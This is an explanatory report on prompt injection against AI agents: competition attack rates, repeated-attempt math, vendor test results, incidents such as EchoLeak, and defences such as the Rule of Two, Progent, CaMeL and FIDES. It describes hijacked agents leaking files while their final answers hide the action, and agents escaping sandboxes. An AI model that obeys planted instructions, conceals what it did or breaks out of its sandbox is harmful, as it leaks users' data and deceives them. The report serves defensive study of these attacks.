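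In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of this. The published rates therefore understate how often agents obeyed. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its final answer gave no sign of it in roughly half of those cases. The most resistant models, including Opus 4.5, carried out the harmful action in 1% to 3% of attempts. These larger numbers are the relevant ones for estimating how often an agent would send the payroll file.

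For each model, the running total of successful attacks rose in roughly a straight line, so later attempts succeeded about as often as earlier ones. The lines would have flattened if the participants had been running out of ideas. For several models the line became steeper for a while, probably because someone found a text that worked and similar texts followed. One family of nearly identical texts worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models.

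Attacks that worked on a strong model also tended to work on weaker ones. The organisers took 44 attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 and tried them on the other models, where 44% to 81% of them worked, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus 4.5.

The organisers gave participants more information than a real attacker would usually have. Participants could read the whole conversation before writing their text, and they knew exactly which action they had to make the agent take. Most models also ran without the filters that companies often add and without extended thinking, in which a model reasons in writing before it acts. When the organisers retried a collection of successful attacks, the attacks worked on Kimi K2 30% of the time with thinking and 35% without it.

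Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for attacks of this kind. That is fair given the information the attackers had, but less fair given their varying skill. The rates average over all participants, but a small number of skilled ones produced a disproportionate share of the successes, so a system attacked by one of them would face a higher risk than the average suggests. The organisers also tried each attack only once, although the same text can fail on one run and work on the next.

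### What repeated attempts add up to

Even at the lowest rate in the competition, an attacker who can keep trying has a substantial chance of succeeding. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − (1 − 0.005)^100, or 39%. At 8.5% per attempt, the chance is 59% after only ten attempts.

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same, independent chance of success. Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can err in either direction. One reason is that attackers learn which texts work. When the organisers reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. An attacker may therefore need hundreds of tries to find a text that hijacks one of these models, but each later use of that text has about an even chance of working, or better.

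The opposite error occurs when some targets are much harder than others. In Anthropic's July tests of Claude Opus 5, an automated attacker had 200 tries in each of 14 scenarios where the agent operated a screen, and 0.54% of the 2,800 attempts succeeded. If every attempt had had that same chance, the attacker should have succeeded at least once in about nine of the 14 scenarios. Instead, all of the roughly 15 successes came from a single scenario, where the success rate was about 7.5%.

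The average of 0.54% therefore describes none of the 14 scenarios. An attacker whose target resembled the weak scenario would have a 98% chance of succeeding within 50 tries, even assuming the tries are independent, while an attacker facing any of the other 13 might never succeed.

The next table compares measured results for repeated attempts with what the formula predicts from the rate for a single attempt. Gray Swan supplied all the attacks. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported the results for Opus 4.5, which come from an older test than the rest.

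| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Measured chance of a success | Chance if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |

The measured chance is lower in every row, as one would expect if successes cluster in a few weak places. Opus 4.5's single-attempt rate in this older test is 4.7%, compared with only 0.5% in the public competition. The older test used attacks that The Decoder described as very strong, while the competition counted every attempt, including the bad ones.

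The formula ignores the risk of detection. Anthropic points out that a person who keeps sending hostile messages to the same target is more likely to be noticed. But an attacker who doesn't care who the victim is can put one text on a public web page and wait for many people's agents to read it, so that each victim is exposed to only one attempt.

### Where the newest models stand

Gray Swan has since run another round, with 28 new scenarios built around irreversible harms such as deleting data or leaking private files. The organisers kept 1,130 of the participants' attacks, all of which worked across several models. Anthropic published results for these attacks in the system card for Claude Opus 5, the testing report released with the model. All the models used extended thinking.

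An attacker with 15 tries had a 2.0% chance of success against Anthropic's Opus 5, compared with 2.6% against its Mythos 5 and 5.9% against its Sonnet 5. Among other companies' models, Meta's Muse Spark had the lowest rate, at 16.5%. The rates for the three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 were 20.0% for Sol, 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna. The comparison predates GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September.

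Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results. It proposed the original competition and advised on its design, although Gray Swan ran it and hid the models' names from participants. Afterwards, the organisers gave each company the attacks on its own models so that it could improve those models. More importantly, this later test is static, meaning that people developed its attacks against other models and nobody revised them against Opus 5.

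Anthropic therefore also reports tests against attackers who adapt. Shade, an automated tool from Gray Swan, carried out the attacks in the coding and computer use tests. Professional red-teamers (people hired to find a system's faults by attacking it) wrote the attacks for the browser test. The figures below are for models with extended thinking. Each cell gives the share of attempts that succeeded, followed by the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

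| Setting | Tries per scenario | Opus 4.8, no safeguards | Opus 5, no safeguards | Opus 5, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 7.03%, 23 of 40 | 0.56%, 13 of 40 | 0.18%, 4 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 7.14%, 7 of 14 | 0.54%, 1 of 14 | 0.25%, 1 of 14 |
| Web browser | 10 | 31.5%, 81 of 129 | 3.70%, 11 of 129 | 0%, 0 of 129 |

The improvement over Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released only two months earlier, is large in all three settings. It may be somewhat overstated for coding, because Shade practised on earlier models before Anthropic used it to attack the new one. In the computer-use test, Shade worked directly on the test cases.

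Extended thinking does not consistently make attacks less successful. Without it, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded more often in coding (17.44% of attempts) but less often in the browser (17.8%). The competition's results without extended thinking may therefore overstate how vulnerable some models are and understate it for others.

Anthropic has since released two newer Claude models, Opus 5.5 and, in October, the cheaper Haiku 5.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it includes, but the summary says the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's leading models against adaptive attackers in coding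 and computer use. It did worse than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark, mostly when it had to operate a screen.

Comparable figures from other developers are harder to find. VentureBeat found that OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 covers prompt injection only in a test of known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services such as a mail account. That test is static and covers a single route into the system, so the two companies' cards don't show how GPT-5.5 would do against an attacker like Shade.

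### The case that the problem is nearly solved

Some people have read the Opus 5 results as a sign that prompt injection is close to being solved. The Decoder's headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, limits the claim to web browsers, where a solution had seemed least likely. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, made a broader claim. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes him as saying that with several layers of defences, the success rate "drops to ~0". The security researcher Bruce Schneier was more restrained in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), where he passed on the benchmark results and called the chart interesting.

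The case rests first on how quickly attack success rates have fallen. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that a single attack on Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface worked 17.8% of the time, and that the rate rose to 78.6% with 200 tries. That would be 11 scenarios in a test of 14. By July, 200 tries against Opus 5 succeeded in only one of 14 scenarios. If the scenarios were the same, Anthropic stopped the attacks in ten of those 11 in under six months. The results for Haiku 5.5 suggest that the improvement is also reaching models that companies use for cheap, repetitive work.

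Anthropic's products use probes, which inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. Some also offer auto mode, which adds a classifier that can block a dangerous tool call before it runs. With auto mode on, an attack has to get past the probes, the model and the classifier, so the combination can be very strong even though each layer is imperfect. A real attacker would also know far less about the system, and usually get fewer tries, than the attackers in Anthropic's tests.

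This is good evidence that one company's products have become much harder to attack, but weaker evidence about the model itself. Mythos 5 also scored zero in the browser test with auto mode on, yet without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 71 of 129 scenarios. The zero must be due largely to the safeguards, which anyone running the model in other software may not have.

Even with zero successes in 129 scenarios, the true success rate could plausibly be as high as 2.3%. VentureBeat reported in May that no attack had succeeded against Opus 4.8 in any of the 129 environments with safeguards on and thinking off. But in July Anthropic recorded one success against it without thinking, even with auto mode on.

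It is less clear how well the layers would withstand an attacker who had studied them. Nasr and colleagues got past combinations of detectors, although they did not test auto mode. In coding, probes reduced the success rate against Mythos 5 only from 0.45% to 0.41%, and the number of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded rose from 8 to 11. Anthropic describes the browser test as curated environments that contain high-quality attacks, but it does not say whether the red-teamers had revised those attacks against auto mode. The July card had no results from Anthropic's public bug bounty, in which outsiders attack the finished model, because the company was still setting it up.

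Success rates also depend on the kind of attack. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's attack emails almost never worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6 until an attacking model could revise them, and then they worked in nearly every scenario. Opus 5 is newer and may resist such emails better, but a low score on other attacks does not show that it does.

Developers' own claims have mostly been more modest than the headlines. In a December 2025 statement about its Atlas browser, OpenAI said prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved, and that is still its best-known position. When Anthropic released Opus 4.5, it called a 1% attack success rate a "meaningful risk" and wrote that no browser agent is immune. The test behind that figure gave the attacker 100 tries in each environment. In July, after much better results, Anthropic still called prevention one of its highest priorities.

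Cherny's "~0" and OpenAI's "never" can both be true. Cherny was describing how often attacks got through a particular set of defences in tests, while OpenAI was denying that anyone could promise immunity. The July results make deterrence achievable for some products, provided that the attackers' gains are modest, but they do not provide the guarantee that a bank or hospital might want before it lets an agent act without other limits. Most of the industry has not reported results like these.

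### Attacks on products in use

Security researchers have shown many times that the attack works outside test environments. The best-known example is EchoLeak, which Aim Security disclosed in June 2025. A single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's mail and documents, leak internal information without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, fixed it on its own servers, and said no customers had been affected.

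EchoLeak closely resembles the example of the mail assistant and the payroll file. The assistant had access to private data, a stranger could write to it, and the data could get out. A large company with a capable security team released a product with all three of these weaknesses. The case does not establish how many others have done the same, or whether any criminal found the flaw before Aim Security did.

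Dziemian and colleagues cite a series of similar demonstrations by the researcher Johann Rehberger against Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT and the coding agent Devin. In late August 2026, Four Signals' *Prompt Injection in Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026) pointed readers to a post on that subject on Rehberger's blog, Embrace The Red. Such demonstrations show that a particular product was open to attack at a particular time. Counting them doesn't give a success rate, because researchers look for such flaws and publish when they find one.

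Google's researchers also found malicious instructions planted on the open web. They searched a large crawl of web pages in 2026 and found that such attempts had increased by 32% in three months, a pace that would roughly triple the number if it continued for a year. The increase shows growing interest among attackers, but it is weak evidence of how often they succeed. A crawl can count only the planted texts, which do no harm unless an agent with useful powers reads and obeys them.

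Yet known harm remains rare. OWASP, a non-profit foundation whose lists of security risks many software developers follow, said in its August 2026 ranking that few incidents are on record. This deserves some weight because millions of people use assistants that read untrusted content, and the attack methods have been public for years. If hijacking these products were both easy and profitable, many users should have had money stolen by now.

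The record is less informative about thefts that nobody notices. People will complain to the bank if their money disappears, but a user whose assistant has sent a stranger a copy of a document may see only an ordinary summary. Even if the company later discovers the leak, its records may not show that a planted instruction caused it. Most participants in the Gray Swan competition had to hide what the agent had done to score, and they succeeded thousands of times.

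Incidents may also be few because attackers have had few opportunities. Until recently, many assistants could read and write text but could not send files, make payments or run programs unattended. Criminals had little to gain from hijacking them, and cheaper methods such as ordinary phishing still worked. The number of incidents so far reflects those conditions as well as the strength of the defences, so no one can use it to predict what will happen as companies give agents wider powers. Attacks can take years to become common, and SQL injection took more than a decade to reach its peak.

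## Limiting what the agent is able to do

Containment means limiting in advance the damage an agent can do, on the assumption that planted text will sometimes hijack it. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) argues for it by comparing prompt injection to social engineering, in which someone manipulates an employee into handing over money or information. OpenAI says the most effective attacks it sees in practice increasingly work this way. In 2025, outside researchers reported an email to the company that read like ordinary office correspondence and worked on ChatGPT in half of the tests. Filters usually miss such emails because they often lack the context to recognise a lie.

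OpenAI compares defending an agent to managing risk in a customer-service department. An employee there can give refunds, and some customers will lie about a missing parcel or make threats to get one. The department expects some of them to succeed, so its software caps the refunds a customer can receive. OpenAI advises developers to place the same controls on an agent that a person in its job would face.

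A cap enforced by software holds however persuasive the attacker is, but the designer has to cap the right quantity. For example, if the software limits payments to $50 per customer, a hijacked agent cannot pay any one customer more than that. An attacker with 200 accounts could still collect $10,000, so the company also needs a limit on total payments.

OpenAI's guide for companies, *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026), gives two measures of what is at stake. The effective blast radius is the harm still possible with the controls in force. The maximum completed effect is the most serious thing the agent can do before it needs another independent decision. Even if a person must approve every email the mail assistant sends, the assistant can still open the payroll file on its own. The guide notes that approving or refusing the email does not undo the fact that the assistant has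 read the file, and that the data might leave by another permitted route.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

In June 2025, Willison gave the name "lethal trifecta" to three capabilities that are dangerous in combination:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could be used to steal data

He wrote that an attacker can easily trick an agent with all three into sending out private data, and that users can stay safe only by avoiding the combination. Even without email, a tool that can load a web page or an image, or show the user a link to click, may provide enough external communication for the attack.

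Willison noted that companies usually fix a reported leak by closing the route the data took. They cannot do this for users who connect tools from different suppliers. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking tools to models, makes it easy to connect tools this way. Even a single connector can supply the whole combination. GitHub's official one could read public comments written by strangers, open private code and publish changes.

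Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned the idea into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- [A] It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It can have access to sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change state or communicate externally.

Some tasks need all three properties in a single session, without a restart that empties the context. Meta says an agent doing such a task should not operate autonomously. At a minimum, it needs supervision through human approval "or another reliable means of validation".

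The trifecta covers only data theft. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) welcomed Meta's addition of state changes, which covers attacks that delete files or make payments.

Meta also lets an agent swap one property for another during a session. An agent might search the web first, then permanently lose its outside connections before it opens internal systems. The switch has to be permanent because any planted text from the web stays in the agent's context.

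Some at Anthropic think a well-defended agent can now keep all three capabilities. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes the company's August 2026 decision to make auto mode the default in most Claude Code plans. Anthropic had commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 attack scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models with auto mode on. Anthropic's Thariq Shihipar said the announcement should have been titled "defeating the lethal trifecta".

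The result is strong, but with only 72 scenarios, the share an attacker could break might still be as high as 4%. Willison asked for more independent confirmation and said he would put more effort into running agents without access to harmful data or tools.

### Removing one capability from the mail assistant

Meta illustrates its rule with an "Email-Bot" much like the mail assistant. The table removes one of the three properties at a time.

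| What the designer removes | Attack that ends | Task the user loses | What an attacker might still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content: the assistant reads mail only from trusted senders | The stranger's message never reaches the model | Summaries that include new customers and other strangers | Write from a trusted colleague's account after breaking into it |
| Private data and sensitive systems: the assistant sees only a message the user pastes in, and sends from a separate account | The assistant has no payroll file to send | Summarising the inbox and searching the files | Make the assistant send spam |
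| External communication and changes of state: the assistant can only read and summarise | The payroll file cannot leave | Replying, forwarding and filing mail | Put a false deadline in the summary |

Private data is the hardest of these to remove because the inbox is itself private. Removing file search would protect the payroll file, but the assistant could still read years of correspondence, possibly including password-reset messages. Willison considers the ability to send data out the easiest to restrict without making the assistant much less useful.

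Meta's own version of that restriction is milder than the one in the table. It lets Email-Bot write to trusted recipients, or to anyone once a person has checked the draft. But even sending mail to a trusted recipient can be risky. Microsoft let its agent Copilot Cowork email its own user without approval, and Willison reported in May 2026 that opening such a message could leak the user's files.

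ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, which became available on personal accounts in June 2026, limits outgoing network requests that could carry data to an attacker. OpenAI says planted text can still reach the model and make its answers less accurate. Willison liked the design because fixed rules enforce the limits, but he took the mode's existence to mean that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly stop a determined attacker. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, said the mode was for people at higher risk and meant losing some functionality.

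### Narrower permissions

Designers can often narrow a capability instead of removing it. With read-only access to the user's files, the mail assistant could not delete or alter them, though it could still disclose their contents if it had a way to send them. OpenAI warns in its guide that an update can add a write action to a connector that used to be read-only, and advises companies to block new actions until someone has reviewed them.

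Credentials, the passwords and digital keys that let a program into a service, can be restricted too. OpenAI recommends keys that expire quickly and work for only one task and one service. Stopping a hijacked agent does not necessarily cancel its keys, so the company running the agent must be able to revoke them separately.

The security company Sophos, in a sponsored article for SC Media, suggests keeping keys away from the agent. The agent requests an operation by name, and a separate program holds the key and carries out the operation. An attacker who hijacks the agent can't steal a key from it, but can still make it request the operation.

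A sandbox is an environment that limits which files, programs and network addresses an agent can reach. Willison (2026) agreed with Rehberger in August that a sandbox is the only safe way to run an agent that might attract an attacker. Rehberger also advised restricting outgoing connections and keeping cloud credentials out of the agent's reach. In the demonstration that prompted this advice, auto mode's classifier allowed a malicious program to start and then blocked Claude's attempt to stop it. Willison later accepted a reader's point that this was not a classic prompt injection, because Claude had not followed a planted instruction. The classifier's two errors are still evidence against relying on a classifier alone.

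Network limits are usually allow-lists, which name the permitted addresses and block the rest. Allow-lists can also cover commands. OpenAI advises companies to put each limit as close as possible to the effect it is meant to prevent. For example, the payment system should enforce the spending threshold, and the system that stores a company's code should refuse unsafe changes.

The guide gives the example of a coding agent that reads planted instructions to install unapproved software and switch off a security test. If the agent can only propose changes, the attack may waste the agent's time or produce a harmful proposal, but nothing reaches the live product without a further decision.

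### Permissions for a single task

A permanent allow-list has to cover every task a user might set. The mail assistant needs permission to send mail for some requests, so it would keep that permission even when it is only summarising the inbox. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) proposed a policy check whose rules change with the task.

Before the agent reads anything untrusted, a language model turns the user's request into a list of permitted tools and details. If the user asks for a summary of the inbox, the list might contain only the tool that reads messages. Ordinary code then checks every tool call against the list. It blocks any call the list doesn't allow and returns the reason to the agent, so the agent can continue with the user's task. The payroll attack would fail in its second pass, when the assistant tried to search the files.

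Some tasks need more permissions as they proceed. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, a user asks the agent to do whatever is on a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The agent has to read the email before it learns that it must summarise recent messages and post the summary on Slack, a workplace chat service.

Progent's language model can propose new rules at this point, but it may have just read planted text. A solver, a program that can prove statements about formal rules, therefore compares the new policy with the old one. The new policy takes effect automatically only if it allows no tool calls that the old one didn't. Any other update is an expansion, which the operator can send to a person for approval. The operator can also set the software to accept or refuse all expansions. On AgentDojo, 6% of updates were expansions.

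Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo and on ASB, another benchmark of attacks on agents. The table shows how often static attacks succeeded.

| Benchmark | Agent's model | Without Progent | With Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| AgentDojo | Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.8% | 0.5% |
| AgentDojo | Meta-SecAlign-70B | 4.8% | 0.3% |
| ASB | GPT-4o | 70.3% | 3.9% |

The Progent paper reports that GPT-4o completed about as many ordinary tasks with Progent as without it, and that other models completed as many or slightly fewer. When attacked on AgentDojo, the models completed more of their users' tasks with Progent than without it. The results for Claude and SecAlign suggest that restricting an agent adds protection even when its model already resists most attacks.

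These low rates came from the rules themselves and from a language model that seldom proposed dangerous new ones. The solver blocked nothing, because Shi and colleagues set the software to accept every expansion, to imitate a careless user. When they froze the initial rules instead, the rate on AgentDojo was 2.5%, probably because updates also tighten rules, for example by naming the one permitted recipient. With human review of the initial rules and every expansion, the rate fell to zero, but the experiment assumed a security-conscious reviewer who would reject an attacker's address.

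Three adaptive attacks, one of them automated, raised the success rate only slightly. This is encouraging, though Nasr and colleagues put far more effort into breaking the twelve defences they tested.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* warns that people make mistakes when they write such rules by hand, and that planted text may lead the update mechanism to loosen them. When Progent's rules were generated automatically, most of its failures on ASB involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled legitimate ones. Handwritten rules that drew on knowledge of which tools to trust reduced the attack success rate on ASB to zero.

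### When the rules permit the attack

Ariel Fogel, a security researcher at Pillar Security and a contributor to OWASP, criticised common forms of containment at a London conference in June. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026), he said that allow-lists had made some attacks easier because the commands the agent needed were already approved, and that in other cases the agent's output had changed the boundaries of its sandbox. He called the trifecta and the Rule of Two "helpful heuristics for reducing blast radius" but not complete defences.

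The magazine's account does not name the products involved, but Willison has collected several cases in which an allow-list or a similar rule failed:

| Product | What the restriction wrongly permitted | What researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Salesforce Agentforce, September 2025 | A domain whose registration had expired | Data about sales leads |
| Google Antigravity, November 2025 | A public service that anyone can use to collect data | Code and credentials |
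| Anthropic's Claude Cowork, January 2026 | An Anthropic service on which attackers could also have accounts | The user's files |
| Anthropic's Claude chat, July 2026 | Links found inside pages that Claude had already opened | The user's name, home city and employer |

All four were demonstrations by researchers, not known thefts. In each case the software enforced its rules, but the person who wrote them had trusted an address or a type of link that an attacker could use. Salesforce corrected its list and added another restriction on links, and Anthropic stopped Claude from following links inside the pages it fetches.

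Antigravity also had a rule against reading certain protected files, but the agent got around it because the rule covered only some of its tools. Designers therefore have to consider what the tools can do together. OpenAI's guide recommends testing combinations of tools, since an agent that can read sensitive data with one tool can leak it if another tool can send it out.

Sandboxes can fail because nobody has switched them on. Sophos says most agent software includes some kind of sandbox but often leaves it off by default, as Claude Code does. Agents have also escaped from sandboxes, sometimes because they could not finish a task inside. Even a working sandbox does not stop an agent from misusing the tools it needs for its job. An agent with secrets and internet access can leak those secrets from inside the sandbox.

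### Harm with only two of the properties

Fogel also said that research had already shown that attacks can work with only two of the three conditions. Meta's original diagram marked the combination of untrusted input and changes of state as safe. Willison objected, in an addition to *New prompt injection papers* (2025), that this pair can do harm without any private data. For example, an agent that maintains a public web page could deface it at a stranger's request.

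Meta warned that its rule does not cover lesser consequences, such as misinformation in an agent's answer. It called the rule a supplement to the older principle of least privilege, under which a program gets only the permissions it needs. The web page agent shows why both are necessary. It satisfies the Rule of Two, but it might need permission only to correct opening hours, not to replace the whole page.

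Starting a new session does not always remove untrusted content either. Many agents save notes for later use, and Sophos compares a poisoned note to a backdoor that opens in every session. If the mail assistant saves the stranger's instruction as a note, it will read that instruction again tomorrow, even if it opens no mail from strangers.

### Permitted-action attacks

No rule about tools can stop the mail assistant from reporting a false payment deadline. Shi and colleagues say that Progent does not cover attacks on an agent's text output or attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs. They removed two such attacks from AgentDojo. Both steered the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel. Progent's 1.0% therefore does not measure attacks that use only permitted actions.

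They argued that these two attacks were unrealistic because someone who controls the information about a hotel can falsify it, and that would fool a person too. This is reasonable for hotels, but less so for the mail assistant. A user who opens a stranger's email can see who sent it and judge the deadline accordingly. If the assistant repeats the deadline without naming the sender, the user loses that clue.

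Some permitted actions have legal or financial consequences. OpenAI's enterprise guide describes an agent that processes invoices and notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. The agent tries to renew it so that work can continue. The supplier and the amount are both within the rules, but nobody authorised the agent to enter into a contract. In OpenAI's example the agent makes this mistake without an attacker's involvement, but an attacker could cause the same payment by planting a reminder. To block such a payment, the rules must describe the task as well as the supplier and the amount.

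*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) proposes SARA, a system that tries to do this. If a user asks an agent to send the quarterly report to Alice, the agent first has to search for the file to get its identifier. SARA lets the search result supply that identifier but not a second recipient. To do so, it checks consequential tool calls against the user's request and the results of earlier authorised steps, and records which actions untrusted text suggested (a form of origin tracking).

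Attacks succeeded in at most 0.63% of cases in SARA's four main tests. But SARA has to interpret what the user meant, and its designers do not assume that it always does so correctly, so it lacks the certainty of a fixed rule about addresses. The tests also counted only unauthorised effects outside the agent, such as sending a file or changing a record, so a false summary would not have counted as a successful attack.

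### Which jobs survive restriction

Restricting an agent works well when its job doesn't need all three properties. Meta's examples include a research assistant that browses the web without access to private data, and a coding agent that works on internal systems but reads only material from authors the company trusts. A mail assistant that summarises messages and drafts replies for the user to send is still useful, as long as a false summary would do little harm.

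Other jobs require an agent to read untrusted text, access private data and take actions. A customer-service agent has to read what strangers write, look up their orders and issue refunds. If it can't do one of these, someone else has to, although capping refunds can limit the loss. A mail assistant that answers new customers by itself using the company's files has the same problem. Tasks like Alice's to-do list are also difficult, because the permissions they need depend on text the agent has not yet read.

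Sophos argues that these are often the agents companies want most, and that excessive restrictions have caused trial projects to fail. OpenAI's guide adds that controls that obstruct legitimate work can drive people to less supervised tools.

Meta concedes that its rule will be hard to apply to some popular uses, such as background processes, where human approval is disruptive or ineffective. If a company wants its mail assistant to answer new customers overnight, nobody will be awake to approve the replies. Without another reliable check, the company must either hold the replies until morning or risk whatever harm the assistant's remaining permissions allow.

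## Keeping untrusted content away from decisions

Progent limits which tools the mail assistant may call, but the same model still reads the stranger's message and chooses among the remaining tools. Other designs separate these two tasks, so the model that chooses actions never reads what strangers have written.

### Two models instead of one

Willison proposed the dual-model pattern in 2023. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text and has no tools. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of finding an address in an email. The quarantined model finds the address, and the privileged model gets only a placeholder, which it can pass to a tool without seeing the address. Ordinary software, called the orchestrator,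 substitutes the real address when the call runs.

If the user asks for a summary of the inbox, only the quarantined model reads the stranger's message. That model may follow the message's instructions, but it can't search the files or send mail, so the payroll file isn't sent.

The pattern is weaker when the task involves private data. If the user wants a reply to a customer based on private notes, the quarantined model needs both the notes and the customer's email. Planted text in the email could make it copy too much of the notes into the draft, and the privileged model would send the draft without reading it.

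### CaMeL, step by step

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), adds origin tracking and a policy check. Origin tracking labels data by where it came from, so that rules can depend on the label. Suppose the user tells the mail assistant to send Maria the file she asked for in her last email. The privileged model sees only this request and turns it into a program, roughly like this:

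```
maria = look_up_contact("Maria")
email = latest_email(sender=maria)
name  = quarantined_model("Which file does this ask for?", email)
file  = open_file(name)
send_mail(to=maria, attachment=file)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program one line at a time:

1. It looks up Maria's address and labels it as coming from the user's address book.
2. It fetches her email and labels it as coming from Maria.
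3. It gives the email to the quarantined model, which returns a file name. The name keeps the email's label, because the email determined it.
4. It opens the file and records who may read it.
5. Before sending, the policy check looks at the labels. A sensible rule here would let the file go only to someone who may already read it.

A stranger's text quoted in Maria's email could make the quarantined model return the name of the payroll file. The program would open that file, but the check would stop it from emailing the file to Maria, because she isn't allowed to read it. The planted text couldn't change the recipient either, since the address came from the address book. It could still make the assistant send Maria the wrong file, as long as it's one she is allowed to read.

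Planted text cannot add a tool call to the program, however persuasive it is, and labelled data cannot go to a recipient the policy forbids. These guarantees require every tool call to go through the interpreter, and they are only as good as the labels and policies. They also assume the user's request contains nothing from an attacker. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that users sometimes paste text from a malicious website into their own prompts, where the privileged model would read it.

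CaMeL's designers report that it solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system. AgentDyn is a newer benchmark whose tasks often force an agent to change its plan. In *ROPE*, Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on AgentDyn as a rival to their own defence, and it completed none of the 60 tasks with any of the four models they used. In 22 of the 60 requests, the user had named the action and every detail, so the need to replan may not explain the whole result.

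### Six patterns

CaMeL is one of several ways to limit what untrusted text can influence. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six and illustrate them with ten case studies.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still influence |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | The choice of action, if the attacker's text is in the request |
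| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before it reads anything untrusted | The details of those calls, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | The answer for that document |
| Dual model | A privileged model plans and a quarantined model reads | The quarantined model's answers |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, as in CaMeL | The values the program passes to its tools |
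| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | The choice of action, but not the wording of the reply |

For example, an assistant might be asked to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. With map-reduce, a separate model reads each file and outputs only whether it is an invoice. Malicious instructions in a file can cause that file to be sent to accounts, but an attacker could achieve the same with a genuine invoice. The instructions can't make the assistant open or send anything else.

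Fixed plans offer less protection when the permitted tools are powerful. An assistant that commits to using only file search and move commands could still move sensitive files somewhere public. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can give reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models, so they recommend building agents for narrower jobs.

### FIDES and the spread of labels

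Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), lets the agent choose its steps as it goes and uses labels on data to decide which steps to allow. Each piece of data has an integrity label, which records whether it is trusted, and a confidentiality label, which lists who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result is untrusted if any part is, and only people who may read every part may read the result. If Ann, Bob and Carl may read one document and Bob, Carl and Dee may read another, only Bob and Carl may read a summary of both.

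The policy check applies two rules. Consequential actions must depend only on trusted data, and information may go only to people its label permits to read it. An operator can relax the first rule for particular details. For example, the operator might require that the decision to send a message and the choice of recipient depend only on trusted data, but allow untrusted text in the message itself.

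These rules block a lot of legitimate work in an ordinary agent, because one untrusted email makes the model's whole context untrusted, and the first rule then forbids any consequential action. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted text in a variable and showing the model only the variable's name. The model can still see the trusted parts of the same result. For example, if a stranger wrote the description of a bank transfer, the model sees the date and amount but not the description.

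If the agent's next step depends on what the hidden text contains, it can have a quarantined model read the text and restrict the form of the answer. An agent checking three emails for a meeting request might accept only a yes or a no. Such an answer holds too little information to convey an instruction, so an operator may let the agent act on it.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and one static attack. Without policy checks, the attack succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent and 21 times against FIDES. With the checks on, it never succeeded against either. The next table shows the share of tasks each agent completed when there was no attack. The last column gives the share of tasks in which the right tool calls or final answer depend on what the agent reads.

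| AgentDojo setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks | Tasks that depend on what the agent reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
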